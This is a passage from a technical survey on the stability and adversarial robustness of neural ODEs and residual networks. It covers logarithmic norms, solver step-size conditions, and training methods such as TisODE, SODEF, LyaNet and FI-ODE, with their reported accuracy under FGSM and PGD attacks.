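*Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) explains why perturbations do not grow when the Jacobian changes slowly and its eigenvalues have negative real parts. If we write the state in the basis of the current eigenvectors, which are the columns of a matrix P(t), the equation contains the eigenvalues plus a term of size ‖P⁻¹ dP/dt‖. When the eigenvectors move slowly, this term is too small to outweigh the negative real parts.

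Suppose the matrix in this example turns at ω radians per unit of time instead of 1. In coordinates that turn with it, the equation has the constant matrix [[0.5, 1 − ω], [ω − 1, −1]], whose eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when (1 − ω)² > 0.5. So all solutions decay if ω is below about 0.29. They also decay if ω is above about 1.71, because the stretching direction then turns too fast for any perturbation to follow it.

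How slowly the matrix must vary depends on the matrix itself, so the threshold has to be computed in each case. *A note on uniform exponential stability of linear periodic time-varying systems* (2019) mentions a family of matrices with a parameter β. Their eigenvalues have negative real parts for β between 0 and 2, but solutions are unbounded once β exceeds 1, so checking the eigenvalues fails to detect the instability in half of that range.

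### Constant weights do not fix this

A neural ODE with constant weights has the same problem, because the variational equation contains J(x(t)), which changes as the state moves. The slope of tanh, for example, falls from 1 to 0.1 when its input moves from 0 to 1.8. Haber and Ruthotto use a training penalty to make K vary smoothly over time, which limits the change in J caused by K but not the change caused by the moving state.

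Markus and Yamabe conjectured that for an equation dx/dt = f(x) the eigenvalue test would nevertheless suffice. If f(0) = 0 and all eigenvalues of J have negative real parts at every point of the space, they expected every trajectory to converge to 0. In the 1990s, mathematicians proved this in two dimensions and refuted it in three or more. One counterexample, by Cima and colleagues, is

dx/dt = −x + z(x + yz)², dy/dt = −y − (x + yz)², dz/dt = −z.

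The system's Jacobian has −1 as its only eigenvalue at every point. Yet substitution confirms that (18eᵗ, −12e²ᵗ, e^(−t)) is a solution, and its second coordinate falls below −260,000 by t = 5.

*A family of Hurwitz polynomial vector fields in ℝ³* (Castañeda and Rebollo-Perdomo, 2026) shows a different way the eigenvalue test can fail. Its three-dimensional equations also pass the test at every point, and their only equilibrium, the origin, attracts nearby trajectories. But a circle of radius 2 also attracts trajectories, so inputs near it go round forever and never approach the origin. This result answered a published open problem.

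Although these equations are polynomials, the second failure can probably occur in neural networks too. The circle persists under small changes to f and its derivatives, so a network that approximates both closely enough in a bounded region would also have such a circle, and would still pass the eigenvalue test in that region. The feature spaces of neural ODEs often have dozens of dimensions, where the two-dimensional theorem does not apply.

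Gradient fields are a large class of exceptions. If f is the gradient of some function, J is symmetric, so its largest eigenvalue equals its logarithmic norm, and negative eigenvalues do guarantee that perturbations shrink.

### From the logarithmic norm to a bound

The logarithmic norm avoids these failures because it limits the growth of the distance at every moment, whatever the direction of the perturbation. Let x₁ and x₂ be two trajectories of the same equation and e = x₁ − x₂ their difference. Then

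d|e|²/dt = 2 e · (f(x₁) − f(x₂)).

Suppose that there is a number δ such that

(x − y) · (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ δ |x − y|² for all x and y.

This is a one-sided Lipschitz condition. It gives d|e|²/dt ≤ 2δ|e|², so |e|² grows at most like e^(2δt). Taking the square root at time T, we get

|x₁(T) − x₂(T)| ≤ e^(δT) |x₁(0) − x₂(0)|.

We can take δ to be the largest value of μ₂(J(x)) over all states x. The bound applies to perturbations of any size. It also holds when f changes with time, provided that δ is the largest value over all times as well as all states. If δ is negative, the equation is contracting.

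Grönwall's inequality has the same form, but uses the ordinary Lipschitz constant L, which is never negative, in place of δ. Using δ can give a much tighter bound. For dx/dt = x − x³ and inputs between −1 and 1, Grönwall's bound at time 5 was 22,000, while δ = 1 gives 148, the true worst case. In Markus and Yamabe's turning example, the logarithmic norm is always 0.5, exactly the growth rate of the unstable solution. But for the matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]], the bound from δ is far too high, as we saw.

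For the neural ODE dx/dt = σ(Ax + b), we do not need to search through all states. De Marinis and colleagues use the fact that

f(x) − f(y) = DA(x − y),

where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes. This follows from the mean value theorem, applied to one coordinate at a time. If every slope of σ lies between m and 1, then

δ = max μ₂(DA),

where the maximum is over all diagonal matrices D with entries between m and 1. For an f with two layers, the same argument leads to the maximum of μ₂(D₂A₂D₁A₁).

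The tanh slopes also affect whether distances shrink. Haber and Ruthotto's matrix K₋ has logarithmic norm −1, so distances shrink near the origin, where both slopes are close to 1. With slopes of 1 and 0.1, the logarithmic norm of DK₋ᵀ is about +0.25, and some distances grow. A short calculation shows that the equation is contracting as long as all slopes lie between m and 1, with m above 0.25. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024) studies how to find the largest range of slopes for which μ₂(DA) stays below a chosen value.

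Because μ₂(DA) is a convex function of D, its maximum δ lies at a corner, where every slope is either m or 1. With 64 features there are 2⁶⁴ corners, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to check one by one, so De Marinis and colleagues use an iterative search. It starts from one choice of slopes, checks for each slope whether raising it would increase μ₂(DA), sets it to 1 if so and to m if not, and repeats until nothing changes. The search can stop at a local maximum below the true δ, and the factor e^(δT) computed from it would then be an estimate rather than a guarantee.

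### A trained network

In *Approximation properties of neural ODEs*, De Marinis, Murari and colleagues (2025) report δ ≈ 4.65 for a network trained normally on MNIST. The network has the usual three parts, with T = 1 and activation slopes between 0.1 and 1. The bound for the ODE block is therefore e^4.65, or about 104.6. Because the last layer has norm 1, the bound for the whole network is 104.6‖A₁‖, where A₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. They describe this as very high and point to the network's steep loss of accuracy under FGSM attacks.

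Training without a constraint on δ evidently does not make δ small. But 104.6 is only an upper limit on how much perturbations grew, and the real factor could be much smaller. For the matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]], for example, the bound is 54.6 but the actual factor is 3.7. The bound for a 64-dimensional network may also be loose because the worst combination of slopes may never occur for real images, or may not last for the whole interval. We cannot infer the real factor from the drop in accuracy, which also depends on the margins between classes and on the first layer.

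### Other ways to measure distance

Some of the conservatism comes from the choice of norm. A weighted norm measures the length of Wx instead of x, for some invertible matrix W. If a constant matrix passes the eigenvalue test, there is a weighted Euclidean norm in which all distances shrink from the start.

For [[−1, 10], [0, −1]], one such norm weights the second coordinate ten times as heavily as the first, which lowers the logarithmic norm from 4 to −0.5. Attackers do not use weighted distances, so we have to convert the bound back to ordinary distance, which adds a factor of 10 here. The ordinary distance is therefore multiplied by at most 10e^(−0.5t), which is 6.1 at time 1 and 0.07 at time 10. The unweighted norm gives bounds of 54.6 and 2.4 × 10¹⁷ at the same times. No fixed W helps with the turning example, because its growing solution is unbounded in every norm.

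The logarithmic norm can also be based on non-Euclidean distances. If distance is the largest coordinate difference, the logarithmic norm is found by adding each row's diagonal entry in J, with its sign, to the absolute values of the row's other entries, and taking the largest of these sums. If distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, the same formula applies to columns instead of rows. *Incremental stability in p = 1 and p = ∞* notes that for d features such formulas take about d² operations, whereas eigenvalue methods for the Euclidean norm take about d³.

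The tests that need less computation are also stricter in an important respect. According to a theorem in the same paper, a diagonalisable 2 × 2 matrix can pass them, even with the best weighting, only if the imaginary parts of its eigenvalues are smaller than the absolute values of their real parts. A matrix with eigenvalues −1 ± 2i, whose trajectories spiral into the origin, fails under every weighting, although some weighted Euclidean norm would show that it contracts. For [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] without any weighting, both of these tests give 9, which is worse than the Euclidean value of 4.

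### Exponents at individual inputs

The logarithmic norm gives one bound for all inputs, whereas a finite-time Lyapunov exponent describes a single input. Computing the exponent requires solving the variational equation along that input's trajectory. For a network that takes Euler steps of size h, this means multiplying the matrices I + hJ for all the steps and taking the largest singular value of the product.

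Kuehn and Wöhrer computed such exponents for neural ODEs that separate two interleaved half-moons of points in the plane. They trained on 4,000 points, with T = 10 and steps of 0.1, and evaluated the exponent on a grid of inputs. One model has constant weights and a two-layer f, and the other has a one-layer f and switches between five sets of weights. In both, the largest exponents form a narrow ridge along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The ridge doesn't match the boundary exactly, because the exponent leaves out the model's last layer.

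Near the boundary, small perturbations grow in every direction in the model with constant weights, while in the other model they grow in one direction and shrink in another. The maximum exponent alone does not show this difference, and neither would the overall bound e^(δT).

The exponent covers only infinitesimal perturbations. For dx/dt = x − x³ and T = 5, the exponent at the input 0.1 is about −0.62, so tiny perturbations shrink to less than a twentieth of their size. But changing the input to −0.01 moves the output from 1.00 to −0.83. The difference between the outputs is almost 17 times the difference between the inputs, and the output's sign, which represents the class, flips. A negative exponent at a test image therefore doesn't show that the image is safe from an attack of realistic size.

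Knowing the exponent λ at every input would be enough to show whether perturbations can grow, since the largest value of e^(λT) is the Lipschitz constant of the flow map. A fine grid comes close to covering every input in the plane, but with 64 features, a grid with only ten values per feature would have 10⁶⁴ points. Exponents can then be computed only at a sample of inputs, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The logarithmic norm gives an upper bound.

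## Does the stability of the equation carry over to the network that is actually run?

The tests on the Jacobian assess the stability of a differential equation, but a computer almost never solves that equation exactly. A residual network or a numerical solver takes a finite number of steps, which can amplify perturbations even when the equation shrinks them.

### The stability condition for Euler's method

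Take dx/dt = λx with a constant λ. A perturbation y follows the same equation, so one Euler step of size h turns it into

y + hλy = (1 + hλ)y.

N steps multiply it by (1 + hλ)^N, so perturbations do not grow as long as

|1 + hλ| ≤ 1.

Suppose λ = −30 and h = 0.1. By time 1, the equation has shrunk every perturbation by a factor of e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. But each Euler step multiplies a perturbation by 1 − 3 = −2, which reverses its sign and doubles its size, so after ten steps it is 1,024 times as large as at the start. Euler's method overshoots because it keeps the initial rate of change for the whole step, although the true solution levels off before the step ends. For a negative real λ, the stability condition is h ≤ 2/|λ|. Here the limit is about 0.067, so a network needs at least 15 layers to reach time 1 without amplifying perturbations.

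In a system of equations, λ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian and may be complex. Haber and Ruthotto state the condition as a lemma for ResNets: forward propagation is stable if |1 + hλ| ≤ 1 for every eigenvalue in every layer. In an ordinary ResNet, h = 1, so the condition requires real eigenvalues to lie between −2 and 0.

Imaginary eigenvalues ±iω fail at every step size, because |1 + ihω| = √(1 + h²ω²) exceeds 1. The rotation matrix K₀, which Haber and Ruthotto favour for preserving distances, therefore strictly fails their own lemma. With h = 0.1, small perturbations grow by only about 0.5% per layer, which accounts for the factor of 1.05 over ten layers in the table above. With h = 1, ten layers would stretch small perturbations near the origin 32-fold. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) gives a simple remedy for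 rotations, which is to use the updated first coordinate when computing the second. Lengths then stay bounded for any step size below 2.

Large steps can also change the predicted class. For dx/dt = x − x³, an Euler step with h = 1 maps x to 2x − x³. The input 1.5 lies well inside the region of attraction of +1, but the first step takes it to −0.375, and later steps converge to −1.

### Products of different steps

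The network multiplies a perturbation by the product of the matrices I + hJ from all its steps. These matrices usually differ from step to step, and their individual eigenvalues do not bound the product.

Consider a tanh ResNet with h = 1 and no biases, and follow a small perturbation of the input 0. Let the Jacobian of f alternate from layer to layer between

[[−0.5, 2], [0, −0.5]] and [[−0.5, 0], [2, −0.5]].

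All eigenvalues are −0.5, so |1 + hλ| = 0.5 and every layer satisfies the lemma's condition. But the product of two consecutive layers is [[0.25, 1], [1, 4.25]], which stretches some perturbations 4.5-fold, and ten layers stretch them about 1,800-fold. Only Haber and Ruthotto's separate requirement that the weights change slowly excludes this example.

If the matrix for each step has norm at most c, then N steps stretch any vector by at most a factor of c^N. It is difficult to get c below 1, because the Lipschitz constant L of f gives only the factor 1 + hL. Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* that the resulting bound grows exponentially with depth. For hL = 0.1 and 50 layers, the bound is about 117.

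### How small do the steps have to be?

A better bound uses the fact that f contracts. Suppose that the logarithmic norm of J is at most −m everywhere, with m > 0, and that J never stretches a vector by more than a factor M. For any vector v of length 1,

|v + hJv|² = 1 + 2h v·Jv + h²|Jv|² ≤ 1 − 2hm + h²M².

The right-hand side is below 1 if 0 < h < 2m/M². *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (Katende, 2025) proves this limit for residual networks. The limit holds however much the layers differ, because the argument bounds a norm.

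The limit on h can be strict. For J = [[−1, 10], [−10, −1]], m is 1 and M² is 101, so h must be below 0.0198, and reaching time 1 takes at least 51 layers. The equation shrinks all distances to 37% of their initial size by time 1, but ten Euler steps of 0.1 increase them 19-fold.

Gradient fields allow longer steps. If f is minus the gradient of a convex function and has Lipschitz constant L, Ehrhardt and colleagues show that Euler's method never increases distances when h ≤ 2/L, even if m = 0. With L = 10 and m = 0.1, this allows steps of up to 0.2, compared with 0.002 under the general formula. According to Sherry and colleagues, no explicit Runge–Kutta method (the family of solvers that includes Euler's) is non-expansive for every non-expansive equation at every step size.

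*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) constructs residual networks with an overall Lipschitz constant of 1, even though some layers may exceed that bound individually. For example, if one layer multiplies distances by at most 1.2 and the next by at most 0.8, the two together multiply them by at most 0.96.

### Do smaller steps help in practice?

*Towards Robust ResNet* (2019) proposed a smaller step size h for ResNets, citing the stability of Euler's method. But in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), ResNets with h between 0.1 and 0.001 had "no obvious robustness", and those with h around 10⁻⁸ were difficult to train. We should expect this, because a layer uses only the product hf, so training can compensate for a smaller h with larger weights. If it does not, each layer approaches the identity, which passes on perturbations unchanged. Smaller steps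 only make the network follow its equation more closely, and the equation may itself be unstable.

*Contractivity of neural ODEs* reports results for a contracting ODE block on MNIST with Euler steps from 0.01 to 0.33, and suggests that contraction weakens at about 0.33. The accuracy figures do not clearly support this. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.0% at the smallest step to 94.7% at the largest, but accuracy under an FGSM attack of 0.06 per pixel was higher at the largest step (63.5%) than at the smallest (58.8%).

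A more basic problem is that the trained network may not approximate any equation. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, trained neural ODEs with various step sizes and then tested them with more accurate solvers. When the training steps were large, accuracy dropped sharply because the weights had adapted to the original solver's errors. Below a critical step size, which differed between datasets, switching to a more accurate solver made no clear difference.

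If a better solver changes the predictions, the network computes a different function from the one a theorem about the equation describes, so we have to examine the network's own steps. Unchanged predictions are weaker evidence that the theorem applies to the network, because Ott and colleagues compare accuracy on ordinary inputs. A model could pass their test even though its steps amplify perturbations more than the equation does.

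### Implicit Euler connections

The implicit Euler method uses the rate of change at the end of the step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h f(xₖ₊₁).

For dx/dt = λx, each implicit Euler step of size h multiplies a perturbation by 1/(1 − hλ). With λ = −30 and h = 0.1, the factor is 1/4, so ten steps shrink the perturbation to less than a millionth of its original size. More generally, if dx/dt = f(x) contracts at rate m, an implicit Euler step multiplies the distance between any two solutions by at most 1/(1 + hm), for any h. *IM-BERT* (2025) cites this kind of stability as the reason for building implicit connections into the language model BERT.

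An implicit network can be stable even when the equation is not, because implicit steps can damp perturbations that the equation amplifies. For λ = 30 and h = 0.1, one implicit step multiplies a perturbation by −1/2, while the equation multiplies it by about 20 in the same time.

The drawback is that xₖ₊₁ appears on both sides, so each layer has to solve an equation. *Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (Li, He and Lin, 2020) does this approximately, with h = 1. The layer first computes the ordinary residual output, then takes K steps of gradient descent on the squared error |x − xₖ − f(x)|², which is zero at the exact solution. Training takes about K + 1 times as much computation, but the connections add no parameters.

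The stability guarantee applies to the exact solution, and a few gradient steps may not get close to it. When hλ = −3, as before, an ordinary layer multiplies perturbations by −2 and an exact implicit layer by 0.25. With an inner step size of 0.05, one gradient step gives a factor of 1.6 and three give 0.74. With 0.1, which Li and colleagues also used, one gradient step gives 5.2, worse than the ordinary layer, because the inner loop is itself an explicit method with a step-size limit.

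The measured gains are modest:

| Test | Ordinary ResNet | With implicit connections |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, FGSM | 88.5% | 91.4% (K = 1), 92.3% (K = 3) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 50 layers, PGD | 44.1% | 45.3% (K = 1) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, wide 34-layer network, PGD | 55.5% | 58.1% (K = 1) |

Extra computation alone probably does not explain the implicit network's higher accuracy under PGD attack. When Li and colleagues deepened a 34-layer network by repeating layers with shared weights, its accuracy under PGD rose only from 35.97% to 36.06%, compared with 37.13% for the implicit version. They acknowledge that, without adversarial training, their model does not stay stable under strong attacks.

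### How adaptive solvers choose their steps

An adaptive solver adjusts its step size as it runs. At each step it computes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and uses the difference to estimate the error. If the estimated error exceeds the tolerance, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it accepts the step and may lengthen the next.

The adaptive form of Heun's method, for instance, compares an Euler step with one that averages the rates of change at the start and at Euler's estimate of the end. For dx/dt = −30x, x = 1 and h = 0.1, the two steps give x = −2 and x = 2.5, so the estimated error is 4.5, and a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 rejects the step. The estimated error is proportional to h², so a step of about 0.0047 should meet the tolerance, though solvers usually take a slightly shorter one as a margin.

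This normally prevents the runaway growth of the fixed-step example, because unstable steps soon produce large error estimates. But the tolerance limits the error of each trajectory, not the distance between two trajectories. If the flow map has Lipschitz constant C and the solver's final error is at most E for each input, then the computed outputs for x and y can differ by up to

C|x − y| + 2E.

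With C = 0.5, E = 0.02 and inputs 0.01 apart, the bound on the distance between the computed outputs is 0.045. The exact flow halves the perturbation, but this bound allows it to grow 4.5-fold. The output can also jump slightly when a tiny change in the input makes the solver reject a step it would otherwise have accepted. *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) found that adaptive steps can also cause gradient masking, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

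### From the pixels to the scores

An attacker changes the pixels, not the initial state of the ODE block. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the Lipschitz constants of the feature extractor, the ODE block as the computer runs it, and the final linear classifier. Each part can stretch what it receives by at most its own factor, so for two images x and y

|scores(x) − scores(y)| ≤ L₃ L₂ L₁ |x − y|.

Suppose that the feature extractor can amplify changes 50-fold, the ODE block contracts at rate 1 until time 1, and the final classifier has Lipschitz constant 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 in the image can become a change of length 5 in the features, which the block reduces to 1.84. The Lipschitz bound for the whole model is therefore 50 × 0.368 × 1 = 18.4, even though the block shrinks every distance. If the highest score exceeds the next by 2, the certificate from the first section covers perturbations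 only up to length 0.077. If the feature extractor did not amplify changes, the certificate would cover perturbations up to length 3.8.

The block would have to contract at a rate of about 3.9 to cancel the factor of 50. This would also shrink the differences between the features of different classes at least 50-fold, which would shrink the margins too unless the final classifier magnified the differences again.

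The product may greatly overestimate the true factor, since the directions that one part stretches most are not necessarily those that the next part shrinks least. Suppose the extractor multiplies one coordinate by 50 and leaves another unchanged, while the block shrinks them at rates 5 and 1 respectively. The bound is still 18.4, but the true factor is 0.37, because the block shrinks the magnified coordinate much more than the other.

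A guarantee about the ODE block alone bounds the distance between two of its outputs in terms of the distance between the features that enter it. It does not bound how far a change in the pixels moves those features, and it cannot show that the predicted class stays the same.

In experiments, making the ODE block contracting helped but fell well short of making the classifier robust. *Contractivity of neural ODEs* constrains only the ODE block. Its contracting model classified 96.8% of clean MNIST images correctly but only 57.7% under an FGSM attack of 0.06 per pixel, compared with 34.3% for an ordinary neural ODE under attack. De Marinis and colleagues also tested a model whose block is non-expansive by design, and its accuracy dropped from 90.2% to 43.7% under an attack of 0.12.

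Certifying the whole classifier is possible, but it requires control over every part. *FI-ODE* (2022) certifies predictions against changes to the image itself. Its ablation tests show that restricting Lipschitz constants is necessary for good results. On MNIST, it certified 95.8% of test images against perturbations of size 0.1 and 81.7% against size 0.2. On a harder image dataset, with perturbations of size 0.141, 67.5% of images withstood attack but only 42.3% had a certificate, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures.

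## How can training make perturbed inputs return to the right equilibrium?

If each class had its own asymptotically stable equilibrium, and every image's features lay well inside the region of attraction of the correct one, the differential equation would remove small perturbations given enough time. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce these dynamics, because the classification loss depends only on the state at time T. Since 2019, several methods have added loss terms that depend directly on the dynamics.

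### A penalty on movement after time T

TisODE, the method of Yan and colleagues, makes f independent of time and adds the steady-state penalty

L_ss = Σᵢ ‖∫ |f(zᵢ(t))| dt‖, with the integral running from T to 2T,

to the loss with a weight of 0.1. Here zᵢ(t) is the trajectory of the i-th training image's features, and |f| is the vector of absolute values of f's coordinates. During training the solver has to continue past the output time T, and the penalty is small if the state has nearly come to rest by then.

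The derivation covers a perturbation that moves the starting point to a point that the original trajectory reaches slightly later, at time T′. Because f does not depend on time, the perturbed trajectory follows the same path with a head start of T′. At time T, it is where the original trajectory will be at time T + T′. The two outputs therefore differ by at most the distance the original trajectory covers after time T, which the penalty limits.

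This argument covers only perturbations that push the state forward along its own path. Most perturbations push it sideways. Take

dx/dt = −5x, dy/dt = 5y,

with an input at (1, 0) and T = 1. The trajectory runs into the origin and almost stops, so its penalty is only about 0.007, but a small change to the second coordinate grows 148-fold by time 1. Yan and colleagues also train on noisy copies of the images. If the penalty applies to these copies too, it would detect the problem, since a copy at (1, 0.01) has a penalty of about 219. The noise may thus supply protection that the derivation does not. In their own tests, the penalty raised accuracy under attack by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

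### Features as equilibria

SODEF, the method of Kang and colleagues, tries to place an asymptotically stable equilibrium at the features of each training image. With z for the features and J for the Jacobian of f at z, the loss for one image is

cross-entropy + α₁‖f(z)‖ + α₂ exp(Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ) + α₃ exp(Σᵢ (−|Jᵢᵢ| + Σ_{j≠i} |Jᵢⱼ|)),

with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = α₃ = 0.05. The first penalty pushes the velocity at z towards zero, which would make z an equilibrium. The second favours negative diagonal entries in J, and the third favours diagonal entries that outweigh the rest of their row. The exponentials keep the last two terms above zero, so that they cannot dominate the loss by becoming hugely negative.

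If every diagonal entry of the Jacobian at z is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, then all eigenvalues have negative real parts, by the Levy–Desplanques theorem. Kang and colleagues use this condition because it avoids computing eigenvalues. It is stronger than they need, because it also makes the logarithmic norm for the largest coordinate difference negative, so small perturbations at z shrink from the start in that measure. Negative real parts alone would still allow perturbations to grow temporarily.

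However, the loss adds up the rows, so one very negative row can compensate for several bad ones. Consider

J = [[−20, 0, 0], [0, −1, 5], [0, 5, −1]].

The two sums in the exponents are −22 and −12, so both penalties are practically zero. But J has an eigenvalue of 4, and a perturbation in the direction (0, 1, 1) grows at that rate. This failure did not show up in the trained SODEF model that Kang and colleagues examined. They plotted the eigenvalues at its features and found them all in the left half of the complex plane, while many of an ordinary neural ODE's were in the right half.

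Equilibria of different classes also need to be far apart. SODEF therefore fixes the weights of the final linear classifier in advance, with one unit vector per class, and makes the largest cosine between any two as small as possible. If the largest pairwise cosine among k unit vectors is a, the squared length of their sum is at most k + k(k − 1)a. A squared length cannot be negative, so a is at least −1/(k − 1), and some set of vectors attains this value. For ten classes, the minimum is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees.

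This classifier accounts for much of the measured gain. Kang and colleagues ran a simplified version on CIFAR-10 with ten features and the linear equation dz/dt = −CCᵀz, which is stable for any matrix C. The table combines two of their experiments, which used a 20-step PGD attack of size 0.1.

| ODE block | Final classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable linear | Fixed, maximally separated | 91.5% | 29.2% |
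| Stable linear | Fixed, random orthogonal | 91.1% | 24.7% |
| Stable linear | Trained | 91.3% | 5.6% |
| Unconstrained linear | Fixed, maximally separated | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| None | Fixed, maximally separated | 91.5% | 20.5% |
| None | Trained | 93.6% | 2.6% |

Using a fixed classifier instead of a trained one raised accuracy under attack by about 18 points without any differential equation, and the stable block added about 9 more. With a trained classifier, the stable block added only 3 points. The experiment also provides little evidence about separate equilibria, because with a full-rank C the equation has only one equilibrium, at the origin, for all ten classes.

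The full method's accuracy under AutoAttack depended strongly on the end time T. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, it was 2.0% at T = 1, 4.9% at T = 5, 30.7% at T = 7 and 79.1% at T = 10. Kang and colleagues expected an improvement, because perturbations need time to die out. But accuracy under Square, the component of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, rose only from 84.7% at T = 1 to 86.8% at T = 10. Gradient masking would also produce this pattern, so independent attacks are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

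### Why the features cannot all be stable equilibria

Kang and colleagues prove that SODEF's ideal cannot be achieved. Their Lemma 3 shows that if the distribution of the features has a density on some open set, then no continuous f can make almost all features equilibria at which every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part.

Their proof uses the continuity of f. If f is zero at almost every point of an open set, it is zero at every point of the set. Its Jacobian there is then also zero, so all the Jacobian's eigenvalues are zero instead of negative.

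The same conclusion follows because asymptotically stable equilibria are isolated. Such an equilibrium attracts every state close to it, but a second equilibrium would stay where it is, so there cannot be one nearby. A finite-dimensional space can contain only countably many of these isolated points, and a continuous distribution gives a countable set probability zero. Almost none of the features can therefore be asymptotically stable equilibria. This argument does not need an open set, so it also applies to features spread along a curve, as long as no single point has positive probability.

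A finite training set is different. Kang and colleagues show that for any finite list of features there is a smooth f that makes all of them asymptotically stable equilibria. Training can therefore succeed completely on the training images and still leave new images unprotected. For example, suppose that a model has one feature, that the training features are whole numbers, and that the equation is

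dx/dt = −sin(2πx)/(2π).

At every whole number the velocity is 0 and its slope is −1, which are the values SODEF trains for. At 0.5 the slope is +1, so if a new image has a feature of 0.5, a tiny perturbation to it grows 148-fold by T = 5, and the perturbation's sign determines whether the state moves towards 0 or 1. This is harmless if the equilibria at 0 and 1 both belong to the correct class, but SODEF's penalties at the training features cannot ensure that.

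Theorem 4 in the same paper offers a weaker goal. It assumes that the classes occupy separate, closed and bounded regions of feature space, and that the features are not uniformly distributed in any of them. For every ε > 0 there is then a smooth f such that

- the average of ‖f(z)‖ over the features is below ε,
- every diagonal entry of J is negative on average, and
- every row of J is diagonally dominant on average.

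If the distribution is not uniform on any open part of a region either, f can also have at least one asymptotically stable equilibrium in each class's region.

The proof picks a point z_l in the region of each class and sets f(z) = −β(z − z_l) there, with β small enough to keep the velocity below ε. Having one equilibrium per class instead of one per image is sensible, but a small β makes the attraction weak. If the features lie at an average distance of 1 from z_l, β has to be below ε, so for ε = 0.01 and T = 5, perturbations shrink by less than 5%. As ε tends to zero, this f approaches dz/dt = 0, which Kang and colleagues use as a counterexample to TisODE. The theorem shows that their constraints are compatible, but not that they make perturbations shrink by a useful amount.

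### The classification loss as a Lyapunov function

Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, do not prescribe where the equilibria should be. Instead, they require the classification loss to fall at a minimum rate throughout the computation. For an image x with label y, let V(η) be the cross-entropy loss that the model would incur if it stopped at the state η. The LyaNet loss penalises violations of dV/dt ≤ −κV:

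max{0, ∇V(η) · f(η, x, t) + κV(η)}.

If this is zero at every state along the trajectory, V falls at least as fast as e^(−κt). For example, a ten-class model that starts with equal scores for every class has V = ln 10, or about 2.3. With κ = 5, the loss at time 1 is at most 0.016, so the model gives the correct class a probability of at least 98%.

The condition applies to one state at a time, so training does not need to solve the differential equation. The Monte Carlo version of LyaNet draws random states and times, evaluates the penalty there and adjusts the weights. According to Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 500 samples per image were enough for a 100-dimensional state. For much larger states, they use a second version that follows the trajectory in Euler steps and checks that V falls from one step to the next.

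In both versions, the state starts at η(0) = 0 for every image, and the image enters the equation through f. Perturbing the image therefore changes the velocity at every moment, so the robustness theorem has to cover a continuing disturbance rather than a change in the starting point.

Suppose that the following conditions hold for a labelled image:

- the model classifies the unperturbed image correctly,
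- dV/dt ≤ −κV holds for the unperturbed image, and
- e^(−κ)V(η(0)), the resulting bound on the final loss, is at most δ.

Let L be the product of the Lipschitz constants of V and of f with respect to the image. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the model still classifies the image correctly as long as

δ ≤ ln 2 − (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)).

Comparing the two velocities shows that the perturbation can raise dV/dt by at most Lε, so dV/dt ≤ −κV + Lε. Solving this inequality up to time 1 bounds the final loss by δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)). If the cross-entropy is below ln 2, the correct class has a probability above one half and therefore the highest score.

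The theorem's proof needs the inequality dV/dt ≤ −κV to hold at the states the perturbed trajectory visits, so satisfying it along the original trajectory is not enough. The Monte Carlo version suits this requirement better because it samples states from a whole region, but no finite sample can establish the inequality everywhere.

The constant L also has to be small, and the limit depends on the norm used to measure changes to the image. With κ = 5, δ = 0.016 and ε = 8/255, the theorem allows L up to about 109 if the norm is the largest change in any pixel value. If the norm is Euclidean, L has to be below about 2, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an attack of 8/255 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues call the choice of norm arbitrary because all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent, but equivalent norms can still differ by a large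 factor. Increasing κ does not necessarily help, because faster convergence needs larger velocities, which tend to increase L.

The theorem also applies to one labelled image at a time, so zero training loss would establish the inequality only for the training images. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues leave new images to future work.

Under a 10-step PGD attack of size 8/255, the Monte Carlo version classified 41.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary neural ODE of the same design. On FashionMNIST, the figures were 53.7% and 22.1%. On CIFAR-100, the gain was under two percentage points. The step-by-step version did slightly worse than its baseline on all three datasets, perhaps because its coarse steps break the continuous condition that the theorem relies on.

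### Staying inside the correct region

*FI-ODE* extends LyaNet with a condition that a computer can verify. It aims for forward invariance, meaning that a trajectory in a given set never leaves it. For a classifier, the natural set is the region of states where the correct class has the highest score. Once a trajectory is in this region, the answer stays correct at every later time even if the trajectory doesn't converge, so it doesn't matter whether T is large enough for convergence.

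In the classification model, the state η is a list of class probabilities that add up to 1. The Lyapunov function for class y is

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − the largest other probability).

It is 0 when the model is certain of class y, and 1 on the decision boundary, where y ties with its closest competitor. To leave the correct region, a trajectory has to cross this boundary, so it is enough to check the velocity there. For protection against every image perturbation of Euclidean length up to ε, *FI-ODE* requires

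∇V · f(η, x) ≤ −ε L_V L_f

at every boundary state η, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and L_f is that of f with respect to the image. Such a perturbation can change the left-hand side by at most ε L_V L_f. Even in the worst case, therefore, the velocity does not point out of the region.

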